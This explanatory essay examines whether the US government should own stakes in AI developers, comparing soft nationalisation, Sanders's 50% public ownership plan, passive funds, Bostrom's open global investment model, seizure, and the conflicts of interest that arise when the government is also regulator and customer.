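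During the financial crisis, the US government intervened in General Motors more as a lender than as its majority owner. In March 2009, the Obama administration made the chief executive resign as a condition of more loans, when the Treasury did not yet own any ordinary shares. By July the Treasury owned about 61% of the company, and it announced that it would vote only on a few central matters, such as electing directors.

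In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis expected the US government to gain control of AI laboratories gradually, through a combination of security rules, oversight, contracts and export restrictions, and to add more controls as the technology became more dangerous. They argued that buying or seizing the companies would be expensive and disruptive, and that officials could get most of what they wanted without it.

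The events of 2026 support much of this. The Commerce Department switched off two Anthropic models in a day, and OpenAI delayed a release because the White House asked. On 3 December the six companies in the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But Anthropic has still not accepted the military's terms for using Claude. Officials with a majority of the votes on its board could settle that quickly, and the soft version gives them no equivalent power.

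### The cases for and against a stake

Sanders supports public ownership because he thinks the public earned a share of AI when developers trained their models on books, code, songs and conversations that millions of people produced. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* quotes his claim that "the foundation of AI is our collective human intelligence". That argument supports sharing the money, but it doesn't obviously require half the stock. A tax on profits would share the money too, but it raises little while companies are losing money, and shares gain value long before there are profits to tax.

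The argument for giving a commission votes is accountability. Four founders can outvote every other shareholder at Anthropic, and one man can do so at Meta. A commission would answer to elected politicians, at least through its appointment, and could weigh harms that investors don't bear. It could also act before a model is finished, because a director can ask about problems during training, while an official with the power to stop releases mostly hears about them late. The weakness is that presidents would nominate the commissioners, so a president who wanted to punish a developer could try to use the commission's half of the votes to do it.

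A passive fund avoids this by giving the state money but no vote. Norway's fund, which Sanders cites with approval, votes its shares but holds no more than 10% of any listed company. A US fund could go further and suspend its votes or cast them in the same proportions as everyone else's, so that its stake gives the directors no advantage either. Altman's proposal could fit this model well. It would not change who decides what to train, but its supporters could fairly answer that safety laws should deal with that.

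In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a model he calls open global investment. One or more private companies would develop artificial general intelligence under rules that their host government sets, and people, funds and governments anywhere could buy shares. He compares this with a national project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and with international bodies modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the satellite organisation. Treaties take years to negotiate, while companies with shareholders already exist, so his model could be in place sooner, which would matter if the technology arrives quickly. Foreigners who own part of the leading companies would also have less reason to fear those companies' success.

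Anthropic's listing moved in this direction, since investors in many countries can now buy Class A shares. But holders of these shares elect at most three of the seven directors, and owning them didn't guarantee access to the company's models in June. If the Commerce Department repeated its order today, a shareholder in Paris could keep his stock and lose access to the company's best models. Bostrom's model also gives the most to people who already have savings. It would spread ownership much more widely than a national project, but the host government would still have the final say.

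Free-market institutes such as Cato and the R Street Institute oppose any stake at all. Government is supposed to be a neutral referee between companies, but "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams", Cato's Tad DeHaven told CBS News. A government that owns shares in one developer may give it contracts, licences or easier rules, and competitors will suspect favouritism even when there is none. The public can share in AI's gains through ordinary taxes, which apply to every company alike. These objections are persuasive against single stakes chosen case by case, as in the current portfolio, but weaker against a fund that owns the same fraction of every large developer and cannot vote its shares.

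The legal basis is also weak. Paisner argues that no law lets the government acquire stock in Intel, and Intel warned investors that a court or Congress might later find the deal void. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* welcomes his lawsuit, which the Commerce Department moved to federal court in April. In a similar case in 2015, a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand 79.9% of the insurer AIG in return for a 2008 rescue loan, but he awarded the shareholders nothing. An appeals court later threw out his ruling because the shareholders had no right to bring the claim. Sanders's plan, by contrast, goes through Congress, although owners would probably challenge it as a seizure of property without payment.

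### Whether a seized company would keep working

Full nationalisation means taking all of a company's shares or assets. The Constitution requires the government to pay a fair price, and Anthropic alone has a market value of around $1.5 trillion. If Congress found the money, or a court allowed a seizure in an emergency, the government would own the model weights, the contracts for machines and the name, but it would still need the researchers to come to work.

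Some companies have kept running well after governments seized them. When Truman took the steel mills in 1952, his commerce secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government. France took Renault from its founder's estate in 1945 and made it a state company. Its engineers finished a small car they had designed in secret during the occupation, and Renault sold more than a million of them. The workers had little reason to leave, because their work and pay stayed much the same.

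Legal power over a company's headquarters doesn't always let a government control the rest of the company. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and a court soon suspended its chief executive. China then blocked exports from the company's large factory in Dongguan, and the Chinese unit told its staff that they need not follow instructions from the Netherlands. Carmakers ran short of chips. The Dutch minister suspended his order in November.

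An AI developer would probably fall somewhere between the two. A small team could keep an existing model running for months, because the weights and the data centres would still be there. Training a better one depends on people who learned from the previous attempts. Such people can quickly threaten to leave, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and the government cannot lawfully force them to stay. Buying their stock at the market price would also remove a strong financial reason to stay, since many would then have enough cash to retire or start a rival.

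Sanders's tax would affect staff differently. A researcher with $10 million in stock would have about $5 million after the company doubled its shares. Moving to another large developer wouldn't help her, because the same tax would apply there. She might join a start-up with sales below $200 million, or a laboratory abroad. Taxing every large company is therefore less likely to cause a revolt than seizing one, whose staff would have offers from all its competitors.

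The U.S. government has kept scientists in its own laboratories by letting someone else employ them. It owned Los Alamos, where scientists built the first atomic bomb, but the University of California ran the laboratory for more than sixty years. Many of the wartime scientists still left soon after the war, when the purpose that had brought them there was gone. A state-owned AI laboratory could copy this arrangement. It would keep more of its staff if they believed in what the state wanted from them, and some at Anthropic would not believe in it if the first instruction were to drop the limits on military use.

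### Owner, regulator and customer

Voting shares and board seats would give a government influence beyond the power to give orders. A state director sees the company's plans early and can propose a safer project as well as oppose a dangerous one. Enough state directors could replace the chief executive. This influence also doesn't depend on an emergency or expire with a statute. Officials could get the same information more cheaply by placing inspectors inside the company, but choosing its managers and projects normally requires control of the board.

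Ownership would also free officials from the legal limits on giving orders. Judge Lin could block most of the Department of War's measures against Anthropic because a department must act within a statute, give notice and not punish speech. Shareholders generally don't have to give a reason for replacing directors. If the government had chosen most of Anthropic's board in February, it could have installed people who sincerely favoured "all lawful uses", and the dispute might never have reached court. But a state majority could also bring new limits. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government for free-speech purposes, partly because the government appointed most of its directors. Users might make the same argument against a state-run developer whose models refuse their requests.

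Ownership creates a conflict of interest when the government also regulates the company. Suppose another order like the one in June cut Anthropic's value by 10%, or about $150 billion. A public fund with a 5% stake would lose $7.5 billion, or about $22 per American. With a 50% stake, it would lose $75 billion, or about $220 per American. A president who paid voters a yearly dividend from that fund would have a new incentive to judge the model safe. A fund with equal stakes in every developer would lose less from an order stopping one of them if customers moved to the others, but it would lose heavily from an order slowing them all.

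A government that is also a customer has another conflict of interest, because its military wants the best model on its own terms, while as a shareholder it wants its own company to win the contract. State ownership may also hurt sales abroad. Intel, which made 76% of its sales outside the United States in 2024, warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder could bring new restrictions in other countries. A European hospital or bank might worry more about a state-owned model that reads its documents than about a chip.

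Trump owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to financial disclosures cited by CBS News. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the government's stakes in 2027. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* quotes Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations as seeing many dealmakers but "no chief investment officer" for the portfolio.

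Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by giving the government's shares to a body with no power over the companies and suspending the shares' voting rights. At Intel, the Commerce Department holds the government's stock, pays out the grants and decides which chips may be exported.
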